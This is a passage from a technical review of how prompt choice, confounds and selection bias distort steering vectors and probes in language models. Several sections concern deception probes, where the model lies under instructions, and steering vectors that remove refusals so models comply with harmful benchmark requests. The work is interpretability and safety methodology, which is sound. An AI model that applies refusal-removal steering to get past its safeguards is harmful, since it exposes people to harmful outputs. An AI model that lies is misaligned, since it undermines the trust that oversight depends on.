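Another possible explanation is algebraic. Along the correctness direction, the average score of B minus that of C is 4(‖u‖² − u·s). This is negative if the self-judgement direction, s, overlaps strongly enough with the correctness direction, u, even when the estimate of u is perfect. A factorial design estimates the two effects separately but does not make their directions orthogonal. The correctness direction may therefore accurately estimate what correctness adds to an activation and still be a poor probe. Projecting out s would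 remove the overlap, so this method can complement balancing the data.

### A steering vector that changes the label

A model's own errors can also create the confound. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.2 1B Instruct could tell if one sentence follows from another. The model answered "entailment" almost every time. For example, it accepted that "Alice is married to Alice" follows from "Alice is married to Bob", and it missed all 4,957 contradictions.

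The steering vector, which was meant to fix this, was the mean activation on items the model got right minus the mean on items it got wrong. But every item it got right was an entailment and almost every item it got wrong was a contradiction, so success was almost perfectly confounded with the correct label.

Yuan and Vlachos raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when they applied the vector only to contradictions. On rules that the model already handled well, the vector lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" on 298 of 500 items. Adding the vector only where the model states its label produced the full improvement, while adding it only during the preceding reasoning had no effect. The vector seems to have changed the label without improving the reasoning.

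Their other evidence is less clear. A vector computed after shuffling the success labels also turned every answer into "contradiction", which they attribute to the same confound. But shuffling should make the expected difference zero, leaving only sampling noise, which rescaling can make as large as a real steering vector. That noise could lie mostly along the label direction if activations vary most there, but its sign would be random.

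The text and the table also conflict on the effect of steering strength. According to the text, no strength restores contradictions without damaging entailments, but the table lists 100% accuracy on the whole benchmark for strengths from 0.25 to 1. It lists 68% at 1.5, the strength used in the main test. If the table is right, some of the damage came from steering too strongly.

### Balancing beforehand or projecting afterwards

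The main remedies differ in what the researcher must know.

| Remedy | Needed in advance | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Balance or cross the prompts | which nuisance variables matter | some combinations do not exist |
| Fit the additive model | the nuisance label of every prompt | the variables are aliased |
| Project out a known direction | the nuisance direction | the behaviour overlaps with that direction |
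| Contrastive covariance steering | labelled examples of other concepts | the other concepts do not share the nuisance |

Balancing makes each imbalance mⱼ zero, so the researcher does not need to know how the model represents topic or length, but does have to think of each variable before collecting the prompts. *AutoLexSteer* automates part of this for vectors that steer from one word to another, such as from "treasury" to "bank". GPT-4o writes a list of clues for each word, as if for a guessing game. Both lists include clues that fit either word, such as "money" and "finance", which hold the general subject fixed. Each list also has its own clues, such as "teller" for "bank" and "bonds" for "treasury".

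Four filters then cut 500 candidate pairs to about 130. They remove pairs that reveal the answer or differ by more than two words in length, pairs that fail a second check by GPT-4o, pairs that a probe cannot separate, and near-duplicates. The probe filter does not protect against confounding, because a nuisance variable can also make the two lists easy to separate.

The paper also reports preliminary results for behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, with source words chosen by hand. On harmful requests, a judge's refusal score out of 2 rose from 0.46 to 1.66 with the paper's method and to 1.36 with contrastive activation addition. On harmless requests, where refusing is a mistake, the scores were 0.28 and 0.58 respectively. The results for honesty were similar. These results are promising, but the two methods use entirely different prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of matching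 the clues.

Projection corrects the vector after it has been computed. If n is a nuisance direction of length 1, the researcher replaces v with v − (v·n)n. This removes everything along n, including any part of the behaviour that lies there. Suppose the behaviour in the earlier example had the effect (2, 1) instead of (2, 0). The difference of means would be (2, 2.2), which has a cosine of 0.93 with the true effect. Removing the topic direction leaves (2, 0), which has a cosine of 0.89, so projection makes the estimate worse in this case.

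Fitting the additive model subtracts only the estimated bias, here 0.4 × (0, 3), and recovers (2, 1). It needs prompts that break the usual pairing of behaviour and topic, and the variance of the estimate grows as these become rarer. Without such prompts, projection can still help, provided the topic direction can be estimated from separate prompts.

Contrastive covariance steering, the method that Xenos and colleagues propose, looks for nuisance directions without topic labels. It works in four steps:

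1. Centre all activations on the average of the concept means.
2. For each concept, measure how far its activations lie from that centre in every direction. The result is a scatter matrix, which counts both the variation within the concept and the distance of its mean from the centre.
3. Subtract r times the average scatter of the other concepts from that of the target, and keep the k directions with the largest values.
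4. Project the target's mean shift onto those directions.

Suppose the target's scatter is 4 along the concept direction and 5 along the topic direction, while the other concepts average 1 and 6. With r = 1, subtracting the other concepts' averages from the target's scatter gives 3 and −1, so the method keeps the concept direction and drops the topic direction. If the other concepts hardly varied in topic, the method would keep the topic direction too.

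On the skewed AxBench data, the method scored 0.543 and its vector had a cosine of 0.071 with topic, so it recovered most of the loss even though no one had specified the nuisance variable. Five to ten other concepts were enough to get most of the benefit.

The method is less obviously suited to a behaviour defined only by its presence or absence. With two classes, the means lie equally far from the centre on opposite sides, and at r = 1 their contributions to the scatter cancel. Which directions the method keeps then depends only on which class varies more along them. Xenos and colleagues also warn that the scatter estimates become unreliable with few examples.

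Researchers can look for the effects of a confound even if they can't identify it. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes a screen that accepts a prompt set only if steering changes the intended behaviour at least 1.5 times as much as any other behaviour measured. The screen can reveal confounds only with behaviours that were measured.

### When the crossed prompts are missing or strange

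Sometimes there are no examples of a combination needed for balance. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing successes and failures within each label, but their main model never got a contradiction right, so there were no successes to use for that label. Swapping the label words at random would separate the meaning from the output token, but success would still coincide almost perfectly with entailment. Mixed fitting has a similar limit, as Jayabahu acknowledges, because it needs labelled examples of deception, and there may be none for a model that nobody has caught deceiving.

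More often the combination exists but is rare. Many deception probes learn to distinguish an honest instruction from a deceptive one, and the researcher hopes that they detect lying. Suppose the model lies at rate h under the honest instruction and at rate d under the deceptive one. If both are equally common, Jayabahu shows that the instruction and the lying agree on a share

½[(1 − h) + d]

of the trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. In one test of Llama 3.1 8B, h was 0.118 and d was 0.688, so they agreed on about 78% of trials. In the additive model, the contrast between the instructions then contains the whole effect of the instruction but only d − h, or 57%, of the effect of lying.

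Only trials on which the two labels disagree can separate them. To get an average of 25 such trials, a researcher needs 100 trials in total if the labels agree on 75% of them, 500 if they agree on 95%, and 2,500 if they agree on 99%. If the model always obeys, the labels never disagree, so adding trials doesn't help.

Uneven cells also make the estimates noisier. For Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics, only 168 of Lu's 4,614 answers were correct but rejected. If all answers were independent and equally noisy, the estimate of each main effect would have about 2.5 times the variance it would have with four equal cells. In a control with different judgement labels, two of the test sets had only 13 and 4 correct but rejected answers, and their results were inconclusive.

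Rare combinations may also be unrepresentative. Lu's results apply to questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, with a confident judgement each time, and self-judgement may work differently on easier questions. The main effects give each of the four cells equal weight, however rare it is in practice. This doesn't matter if the two factors don't interact, but if they do, a few odd cases can strongly influence the direction.

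To remove a confound such as topic, the researcher needs the same ratio of positive to negative prompts in every topic. The topics do not have to be equally common, so each can make up the share of prompts expected in use.

A prompt that is easy to write can still fail to isolate the behaviour. To separate formality from medium, a researcher could write a very formal text message to a close friend. A model might treat the message as a joke, and including such messages would then add irony to the formality vector. Before including them, the researcher can compare the average difference for pairs that use them with the average difference for more natural pairs. A large gap means the effect depends on the setting, and the new pairs may reflect something other than formality.

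## Choosing prompts in the light of earlier results

A researcher who has already run some prompts can use the resulting activations or labels to choose the next prompts, or to discard some of those already run. Both are forms of active selection, which is most attractive when labelling takes a lot of work. Recording a reply's activations takes little compute, but a person may have to read an unprompted reply carefully to decide whether it was deceptive. However, the selected prompts no longer follow the original prompt distribution, and whether this biases the direction depends on how the researcher estimates it.

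### Rules for picking the next text

Suppose the researcher has a large pool of replies with recorded activations, has labelled a few of them, and has fitted a first probe.

Uncertainty sampling picks the reply whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. The researcher labels it, refits the probe and repeats. The rule's weakness is that a probability of 0.5 can mean either that the probe needs more data or that the reply is ambiguous. For example, if people could fairly label a joke either way, more labels won't move its probability away from 0.5, and the rule will keep picking similar jokes.

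Expected information gain avoids this by measuring how much a label should reduce uncertainty about the probe. Let H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), the uncertainty in bits about a label that is positive with probability p. The gain from labelling a reply is

H(average of p over the plausible probes) − average of H(p) over the plausible probes.

Suppose two probes are equally plausible. If both give the joke a probability of 0.5, the gain from labelling it is 0. If they give another reply probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is again 0.5, with an uncertainty of 1 bit, but each probe alone has an uncertainty of only 0.47 bits. The gain is the difference, 0.53 bits, because the label will make one probe more plausible than the other. Uncertainty sampling would rate the two replies as equally useful because their average probabilities are the same.

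For a difference of means, this criterion gives little reason to choose prompts step by step. In the additive model with known noise, the researcher can choose all the prompts in advance, using the optimality criteria above. Earlier results help only if they improve the estimate of the noise or show that the additive model is wrong.

Diversity selection uses no labels and aims to cover the pool. A common version repeatedly picks the candidate whose nearest already chosen neighbour is farthest away. With candidates at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line, and 0 already chosen, it picks 10 and then 2. This avoids near-duplicates but picks outliers early, and in a pool of model replies the outliers may be garbled text.

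### One selection, two estimators

All of these rules can work from activations and earlier labels, without looking at the new label. Among replies with the same activation a, selection is then unrelated to the label y. Writing s = 1 for a selected reply,

P(y | a, s = 1) = P(y | a).

A logistic probe estimates this probability. If the log-odds are linear in the activation, the probe approaches the same weights with or without the selection.

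A difference of means depends on how activations are distributed within each class, and selection changes that:

P(a | y, s = 1) is proportional to P(a | y) P(s = 1 | a).

In a one-dimensional example, activations are normally distributed with a variance of 1, around 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class. The classes are equally common, so the log-odds of the positive class at activation a are 2a. If the researcher keeps only activations within 0.5 of zero, where the probe is least certain, 24% of each class remains. The remaining positive examples have a mean of 0.08 and the negative ones a mean of −0.08, so the difference of means falls from 2 to 0.16. The slope of the log-odds is still 2, because the selection doesn't change the ratio of positive to negative examples at any activation it keeps.

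Choosing prompts by label changes only the constant term of the logistic probe, provided the prompts are sampled at random within each class. For example, a researcher can collect ten times as many negatives as positives without changing either class mean.

| Selection depends on | Difference of means | Weights of a correct logistic probe |
|---|---|---|
| The label only | unchanged | unchanged |
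| The activation only | usually changes | unchanged |
| Both | usually changes | usually change |

The logistic probe loses its protection if the true log-odds are curved, because the best linear fit then depends on where the selected replies lie. The selection must also use no information about the label beyond what the probe's activation contains. A researcher who selects on layer 20 and fits the probe on layer 13 may break this condition, because layer 20 can contain information about the label that layer 13 lacks.

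Selection also affects precision. In the example, a kept reply carries only about 27% as much information about the slope as a random one. But if activations had another coordinate, unrelated to the label, a kept reply would carry about twice as much information as a random one about whether the probe should give that coordinate any weight. Uncertainty sampling is therefore better for finding a probe's direction than its slope. This is useful because the AUROC depends only on the direction.

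### Selecting on the wrong score

With one coordinate, selection can shrink a difference of means but can't turn it. With more coordinates, it can do both. Suppose both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix S, and the researcher selects on a score w·a. Each activation in class y, with mean μ_y, splits into three parts:

a = μ_y + [Sw / (wᵀSw)] · w·(a − μ_y) + r.

The remainder r is independent of the score, so selection leaves its average at zero. If selection changes the average score of class y by m_y, the class mean moves by m_y Sw / (wᵀSw). With d for the original difference of means, the new difference is

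d + (m₊ − m₋) Sw / (wᵀSw).

Selection therefore moves the means along Sw. For these classes, the correct logistic weights lie along S⁻¹d. If w also lies along S⁻¹d, then Sw lies along d, and selection changes only the length of the difference between the means. Selecting with any other score changes the direction of that difference.

For example, let S be the identity matrix and let the class means be (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so that d = (2, 0). The researcher scores activations with a somewhat inaccurate probe, w = (0.8, 0.6). Keeping only prompts that score within 0.5 of zero removes nearly all of the difference between the class means along w. The remaining difference is (0.82, −0.88), which has a cosine of only 0.68 with d and is tilted away from w.

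Keeping the clearest examples has the reverse effect. If the researcher keeps positives that score above the positive average and negatives that score below the negative average, the difference becomes (3.28, 0.96). Its cosine with d is 0.96, and its cosine with the researcher's score rises from 0.80 to 0.94. Because this rule uses the labels as well as the activations, it also affects the logistic probe. The kept classes no longer overlap, so the fitted weights grow without limit.

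### Finding a guess in pure noise

An estimated direction can be biased towards the researcher's guess even when the data contain no signal of the behaviour. Suppose the activation differences from 200 contrastive pairs are pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 50 dimensions. The researcher guesses a direction g and keeps the 100 pairs whose differences have the largest projections onto it.

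Along g, the kept differences are the upper half of a normal distribution, with a mean of 0.80. Selection has no effect in the other 49 dimensions, where averaging 100 differences leaves noise with a squared length of about 49/100. The cosine between the mean of the kept pairs and the guess is therefore about

0.80 / √(0.80² + 0.49) = 0.75.

Without selection, the cosine between g and the mean of all 200 pairs would typically be about 0.14 in magnitude, and it would be equally likely to be positive or negative.

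More data makes this worse. If the researcher keeps 1,000 of 2,000 pairs, the cosine rises to 0.96. Splitting the kept pairs into halves doesn't reveal the problem either. Two halves of those 1,000 pairs have an expected cosine of 0.87, which the correction for split halves converts to 0.96. The check correctly shows that sampling error is low, because the selected noise has a definite mean along g and both halves estimate it well.

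Electron microscopy has the same problem. Biologists find faint images of a molecule in noisy pictures by keeping the patches that match a template, then average those patches to see the molecule. In *Structure from Noise*, Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2025) analyse the case where the pictures contain only noise. They prove that, for a high matching threshold, the averages approach the template if the noise is equal in all directions. If the noise is Gaussian with covariance S, the average for a template x instead lies along Sx, as in the formula above. In one simulation, they selected 20,000 patches from a three-dimensional image of pure noise, and the reconstruction had a correlation of 0.9 with the template molecule.

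Their error bound also shows that the averages approach this biased limit faster with more patches and fewer dimensions. Language models are vulnerable to this because their activations vary mostly along relatively few dimensions.

A researcher can test whether selection alone produced the result by randomly swapping the positive and negative members within each pair and repeating the selection. Swapping cancels the behavioural difference on average, so if the new direction is just as close to the guess, the selection rule could explain the original result by itself. If the model generates its own replies, the researcher can also select prompts using one set of replies and compute the direction from a fresh set. Noise specific to a reply then no longer biases the direction, but noise tied to the prompt still can.

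### Keeping the longest differences

Some methods select pairs by the length of the activation difference. Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues (2025), in *SAFESTEER*, compute this length for each pair of a harmful and a harmless text and keep only the pairs above the median. They reason that when the two texts share a topic, a small difference may mean the model has hardly separated the harm from the content.

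This works if some pairs fail to bring out the behaviour and the rest are about equally noisy. But a difference can also be long because it is noisy. If T/L is 25, noise accounts for 25/26 of the average squared length. Suppose half the pairs have a difference of (1, 0), and the others have (1, 5) or (1, −5) with equal probability. The rule discards every noise-free pair. The expected direction is still correct, but with 100 initial pairs, the variance of the mean rises from 0.125 to 0.5.

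If the nuisance always has the same sign, the rule also adds bias. For example, if the first coordinate is the behaviour, and half the pairs have a difference of (1, 0) and half have (1, 3), the mean of all the pairs has a cosine of 0.55 with the behaviour, while the mean of the longer half has 0.32.

A pruned difference of means, unlike an ordinary one, depends on how the researcher pairs the texts, because re-pairing them changes the length of each difference vector and therefore which pairs are kept. This matters for one of the datasets that Ghosh and colleagues use, in which the unsafe texts have no natural safe partners.

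The experiments don't settle whether pruning helps. Pruned vectors from one version of Llama 2 7B did not produce helpful replies, and vectors from the chat version gave better results, but that comparison changes the model that supplies the vector. To test the pruning rule, a researcher would use one model and compare vectors from the pairs kept after pruning with vectors from a random subset of the same size.

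### Weighting examples by influence

Instead of dropping examples, a researcher can give some of them more weight. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, do this with influence functions, which estimate how a quantity would change if the model had trained slightly more on a given example. Their quantity is how much more probable the model finds a completion that contains the concept than one that doesn't. The method has three steps:

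1. Average the gradient of this quantity over many prompts, each with one completion of each kind.
2. Compare that average with the gradient from each steering example, giving less weight to parameter changes that would disturb the model's other predictions.
3. Turn the scores at each layer into positive weights that add up to one. A temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are.

Lowering the temperature τ reduces the effective amount of data. If the standardised scores are normally distributed, n weighted examples are equivalent to about n·exp(−1/τ²) equally weighted ones. At τ = 1, 700 sentences are equivalent to about 260, and at τ = 0.5 to only about 13. Dixon and colleagues report that the raw scores have heavy tails, which would reduce these numbers further.

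They added the weights to two existing steering methods, AcT and LinEAS, which rescale and shift each entry of the activation instead of adding one vector. The results varied with the method, the model and the task. Weighting lowered the share of continuations that a judge called toxic from 9.5% to 1.8% with LinEAS on Gemma 2 2B, and from 10.1% to 5.2% on Llama 3.2 3B. When the task was to make Llama write about everyday objects, weighting raised LinEAS's success rate from 29% to 42%. With AcT, it lowered the success rate from 25% to 3%, about the same as with no steering, and badly degraded the model's text.

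Dixon and colleagues also ranked the examples by their projection onto a mean difference in activations, which takes much less compute than influence. The rank correlation between projection and influence was 0.32. They conclude that influence captures a signal that projection misses, but the correlation could also be low because the rankings are noisy. A better test would be to steer with weights based on projection and compare the results with those from weights based on influence.

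### Filtering replies with a judge

A judge can check whether the model showed the behaviour. Chen and colleagues made this common in 2025 with persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, use the method for 36 traits of writing style. They instruct the model to show or avoid a trait and generate 5,000 replies per trait. GPT-4.1 mini scores each reply for the trait from 0 to 100. They keep replies meant to show the trait if they score above 50, and replies meant to avoid it if they score below 50. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) describes a similar filter that also removes incoherent replies.

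Filtering helps mainly by correcting the labels. If the model follows only 70% of the instructions to show a trait but all of those to avoid it, the unfiltered difference contains only 70% of the trait's effect. A perfect filter restores the other 30%, though the difference still includes the effect of the instruction itself.

Filtering can also unbalance a balanced design. Suppose half the questions are about politics and half about research, and the filter passes all the negative replies, 80% of the positive political replies and 40% of the positive research replies. Two thirds of the remaining positives are then political, compared with half of the negatives, so the direction contains 17% of the difference between politics and research. Dropping the partner of every rejected reply restores the balance between positives and negatives. There may still be fewer research questions than intended,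 but the researcher can weight those more heavily.

For some traits, the filter removes almost every reply. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) classes a trait as intractable when the method can't produce a usable signal, for instance because the model refuses to write positive examples. A trait with only a few remaining replies is a harder case, because those replies may come from unusual questions.

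A judge's biases can also affect the direction. If a judge scores long replies as more formal, the filter keeps long replies. Subbiah and colleagues used the same judge to filter replies, tune the steering and measure its effect on the original kind of prompt. When they tested the steering on summaries and emails, many traits became much weaker, although a tweet-like style became stronger. They used a different judge, GPT-4o, for those tasks, so the drop may come partly from the change of judge and partly from the change of task. Robertson and colleagues also built and evaluated their vectors with one judging procedure, but they checked their results with two other judge models.

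### Checking whether a behaviour repeats

Some behaviours arise without an instruction, so the researcher has to find them in the model's own text. One existing method finds moments of reflection in mathematical reasoning by searching for paragraphs that contain words such as "wait" or "verify". In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model would reflect again if it restarted from just before such a moment. They generated ten new continuations for each of 541 moments from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Reflection never recurred for 54% of the moments, and it recurred in at least eight of the ten continuations for only 36 of them (6.7%).

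The researchers used the steering vector to reduce reflection, which the model does to excess. On 500 test problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens, this raised accuracy as follows:

| Moments used for the vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0.182 |
| All 541 | 0.426 |
| 36 chosen at random (average of five draws) | 0.425 |
| All, weighted by how often the behaviour returned | 0.448 |
| The 36 most repeatable | 0.496 |

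A stricter threshold of nine out of ten reduced accuracy again, with even fewer moments left.

Zhuang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model. The activation at each moment contains a behavioural direction δ only if the model is committed to the behaviour, which happens with some probability. The average probability was 0.167, so the mean contains about a sixth of δ, and they argue that noise dominates it. But if sampling noise were the main problem, using a random 36 of the 541 moments should have made steering much worse, and it made no difference.

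A constant bias is a more likely explanation. Reflection tends to occur at harder points in a solution than ordinary calculation does, so the difference of means includes an effect of difficulty. Choosing repeatable moments increases the share of δ and leaves the effect of difficulty about the same, so the vector turns towards δ.

The random draws make this stronger evidence than most that selection helps. The filter is also less likely to confirm a guess, because it uses newly generated text and never compares activations with a preferred direction. However, its threshold was chosen using accuracy on the same 500 problems, which may exaggerate the gain.

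### Data that resemble the training data

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, propose computing a direction from examples the model saw during fine-tuning, the later training that teaches it how to respond. They studied the direction that separates refusals from compliant answers in two models built on the same base. The fine-tuning data for Tülu 3 8B are public. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the control, was fine-tuned on different, undisclosed data.

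They computed one vector from each of seven datasets, using 128 examples of each class. They then measured steerability, the share of prompts on which the vector changed the type of response at some strength, averaged over both directions. On Tülu, average steerability was 0.96 for the three datasets from its own training and 0.89 for the other four. On Llama, it was 0.91 for the same three and 0.82 for the others.

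The choice of dataset clearly matters, but these results don't show that training on it is the reason. The advantage was larger on the model that, as far as anyone knows, had not been trained on the data. Tülu's training also included only some of the refusals in one dataset, and vectors from the included and excluded refusals had nearly the same steerability (0.924 and 0.928). The three datasets may instead contain clearer or more varied examples.

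When the fine-tuning data are secret, Bodin and colleagues suggest selecting likely training examples from a larger pool. They use membership inference, which estimates whether a text was in the training data, for instance from how probable the model finds it. They also prove a result about bias. Suppose a share π of the pool in one class comes from the training data, and the mean activation of the rest differs from the training mean by b. The mean of the whole pool then has a bias of (1 − π)b. If selection keeps training examples with probability t and others with probability f, the bias becomes

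(1 − π)f / [πt + (1 − π)f] · b.

With π = 0.5, t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the share of outside examples falls from 50% to 11%, and the bias falls by 78%.

The proof assumes that selection doesn't change the mean activation of either the training examples or the other examples. That would hold if the score were unrelated to the activation within each group. But membership scores also reflect length, style and how predictable a response is, all of which can affect activations.

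Bodin and colleagues found that the assumption fails. On Tülu, vectors from random thirds of a dataset had a median cosine similarity of 0.966 to 0.999 with the vector from the whole dataset, compared with 0.886 to 0.983 for thirds selected by score. Selecting by score also shifted the two classes by different amounts. For one score on Llama, the top third of refusals lay 1.53 standard deviations closer to the compliant answers than the bottom third did, while the compliant answers hardly moved.

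The effect on steering was opposite in the two models. The table shows the steerability of vectors from the 128 highest- and lowest-ranked examples in each class.

| Ranking | Tülu, highest | Tülu, lowest | Llama, highest | Llama, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the model's own preferred words | 0.979 | 0.973 | 0.885 | 0.937 |
| Standardised probability of the least likely words | 0.974 | 0.941 | 0.489 | 0.915 |
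| Average rank over several scores | 0.979 | 0.959 | 0.837 | 0.933 |

Random selections averaged 0.966 on Tülu, with a range of 0.949 to 0.981, so the highest-ranked examples were at best slightly better than random ones. On Llama, random selections averaged 0.943, and choosing the highest-ranked examples made the results worse in every case.

The bias formula predicts no benefit on Llama, because if the pool contains no training examples, π is 0 and the bias stays at b regardless of the selection. The harm must come from an effect that the formula assumes is absent. In the worst case, with a steerability of 0.489, one dataset supplied 29 of the 128 selected refusals and 74 of the 128 compliant answers, while another supplied 41 refusals and 5 compliant answers. The direction therefore contains 35% of whatever distinguishes the first dataset from the rest, with the sign reversed, and 28%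 of whatever distinguishes the second. Selecting equal numbers of refusals and compliant answers from each dataset would remove this imbalance, but not the shifts within each dataset.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

If the researcher knows how likely each text was to be selected, inverse-probability weighting can correct the selection bias. A text that had a 10% chance of selection gets a weight of 10, because it represents ten such texts in the pool.

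In the earlier example, with classes centred on 1 and −1, a researcher might keep every activation within 0.5 of zero and a random tenth of the others. Weighting those others by 10 brings the difference of means back to 2. But this design keeps about 318 of 1,000 positive texts, and their weighted mean is only as precise as the mean of 125 randomly chosen texts. Choosing the same number of texts at random would have given a more precise difference of means. If the researcher had kept only the activations within 0.5 of zero, no weighting could have made up for the missing texts.

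When the researcher picks texts one at a time without putting them back, the chances change at every step. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, show that the simple weights are then no longer correct. They propose the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, which they designed for estimating a model's average loss. From a pool of N texts, the researcher picks M. If q_m is the probability, at step m, of picking the text actually picked, its weight is

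v_m = 1 + [(N − M) / (N − m)] · [1 / ((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1].

The estimate is the average, over the picked texts, of each text's loss multiplied by its weight v_m. If every remaining text is equally likely to be picked at each step, all the weights are 1. With N = 100 texts and M = 10 picks, a first pick with probability 0.05, five times the uniform chance, gets a weight of 0.27, while a first pick with probability 0.002 gets a weight of 4.6.

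The estimate is unbiased only if every remaining text has some chance of being picked at each step. Always picking the most informative text breaks this condition. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning the texts' informativeness scores into selection probabilities, or sometimes picking a text uniformly at random.

LURE can correct averages other than the loss, so it also applies to a difference of means. The researcher uses LURE's weights to estimate the pool's total activation in the positive class and the number of positive texts, divides the total by the number, and does the same for the negatives. A ratio of two unbiased estimates can be slightly biased in small samples, but this bias disappears as the sample grows.

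Removing the bias doesn't always improve the model. Farquhar and colleagues found that LURE improved linear regression but had no effect on neural networks or made them worse. They suggest that two errors partly cancel in a neural network. Active learning favours difficult examples, which makes the estimated loss too high, while overfitting makes it too low.

Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested this explanation with a type of network that overfits less. LURE removed the bias from the estimated loss, but training with it did not improve predictions. They propose that LURE's unequal weights increased variance as much as they reduced bias. Their paper is inconsistent about whether overfitting or active learning caused more bias in these networks, so the experiment doesn't rule out the earlier explanation.

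Unequal weights only add variance to a logistic probe if the probe has the right form and the researcher selected prompts by the activations it takes as input, because there is then no bias to remove. When the form is wrong, weighting can help by making the probe fit the whole pool of prompts instead of just the selected ones. But a probe with 4,096 inputs and a few hundred labels can usually classify all of its training examples perfectly whatever their weights, so the correction may change little. In a difference of means, by contrast, the class means shift whenever the selection favours some activations over others, and weighting corrects this directly if the researcher recorded the selection probabilities.

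## Whether picking what worked overstates steering success

A researcher who tries several prompt sets and publishes the best score will usually overstate how well steering works. This can happen even when every steering vector is a sound estimate, so it is a separate problem from distortion of the direction.

### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The researcher computes a steering vector from each of several prompt sets.
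2. The researcher scores each vector on a limited number of evaluation prompts, so each score is the vector's true success rate plus a random error.
3. The researcher keeps the vector with the highest score.
4. The researcher reports that same score.

Suppose the error in each vector's score is zero on average. The highest score is at least the score of the truly best vector, so on average it is at least that vector's true success rate. The kept vector cannot be better than the truly best one, so its score is, on average, at least its own true rate. The two are equal on average only if the errors never change which vector scores highest.

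Measuring success on fresh prompts, meaning prompts that played no part in computing the vector or choosing any of its settings, removes the fourth premise. The vector may have been chosen partly because of luck on the old prompts, but that luck doesn't affect its score on new ones, so the new score is right on average. The other premises still hold, but they do no harm, since keeping the highest scorer is usually a sensible way to find a good vector.

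Suppose a researcher scores 20 prompt sets on 100 evaluation prompts each, and every set has a true success rate of 0.30. The standard error of each score is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 0.046. The largest of 20 independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero, so the expected best score is about 0.30 + 1.87 × 0.046 = 0.39. The best set would seem 9 percentage points better than the rest, although all 20 are equally good.

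In practice the errors are correlated, because every vector is scored on the same evaluation prompts. If those prompts are easy, all the scores rise without changing which vector ranks first. With a correlation of 0.5, the part of the error specific to each vector has a standard deviation of 0.032, and the expected best score falls to 0.36.

The table gives the expected best score for other numbers of sets and prompts, with independent errors and a true rate of 0.30 throughout.

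| Prompt sets tried | 100 evaluation prompts | 400 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Using four times as many prompts halves the excess. Trying 100 sets instead of 20 raises it by only about a third.

### When some prompt sets really are better

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a general formula. They study systems in which a language model proposes changes to its own instructions and keeps a change if it scores better on a small test. For prompt sets, let s be the standard deviation of the true success rates and e the standard deviation of the error specific to each set. If both are normally distributed, the best of K scores exceeds the winner's true rate by an average of

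(1 − h²) σ κ_K, where σ² = s² + e² and h² = s²/σ².

Here h² is the share of the variance between sets that reflects real differences, excluding the shared error. The factor κ_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for four draws, 1.77 for 16 and 1.87 for 20. The full formula adds the average shared error, which is zero if no earlier choice depended on the evaluation prompts.

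Suppose the 20 true rates vary around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the errors are independent. On average, the best score is then 0.43 and the winner's true rate is 0.37. Selection has found a vector 7 points better than average, but the score overstates its success by 6 points. The overstatement was 9 points when the sets were equally good. It is smaller when they differ because the winning score is then partly due to a higher true rate, not only to luck.

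A researcher who tries only one prompt set can still overstate steering success by publishing only when steering seems to work. Hu and Tang consider a change that makes performance worse by one standard error. It appears to be an improvement in 16% of tests, and in those tests its score is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average.

### Instructions chosen by trial and error

Hu and Tang also measured the effect. In each of 20 rounds, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. They then scored the final version on 600 other questions. In runs whose plans they had recorded in advance, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection questions than on the other 600 when the system selected on 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it selected on 256.

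The overstatement could account for the entire reported gain. In tests where a newer model started from a competent instruction and 16 questions were used for selection, the reported gains were 12.5 points on sorting questions by type and 14.1 points on sorting banking queries. On held-out questions, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second. The same model made large real gains on both tasks when it started from a crude one-sentence instruction, so trial and error can work when there is room to improve.

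The formula predicted the overstatement well on average for changes accepted in the first round. With 16 questions, scores overstated the gains by an average of 9.1 points, and the formula predicted 9.0 after allowing for the system accepting only apparent improvements. In some individual settings, the prediction was off by several points. For changes that replaced an earlier winner, scores overstated the gains by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 the formula implies. A plausible reason is that luck on the same questions had already inflated the current version's score, so a replacement had to exceed that inflated score. The inflation still accumulates, and it had reached about 13.6 points in the second half of the runs. A researcher who keeps revising a prompt set against the same evaluation prompts runs the same risk.

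### Ten random sets of examples

Hu and Tang studied instructions and accuracy, so their figures do not transfer directly to steering. The results of Bodin and colleagues allow a small check on steering vectors. Their comparison for Tülu 3 8B used ten vectors, each computed from a different random set of examples. They subtracted each vector to make the model comply with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 from StrongREJECT.

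The published scores show what would have happened if someone had picked the best of these random sets, though nobody did. The table covers eight of the ten sets at a steering strength of 6 and shows how far the best one scored above the average of the eight.

| Set chosen for its score on | Lead on that benchmark | Lead on the other benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 5.1 points | 2.6 points |
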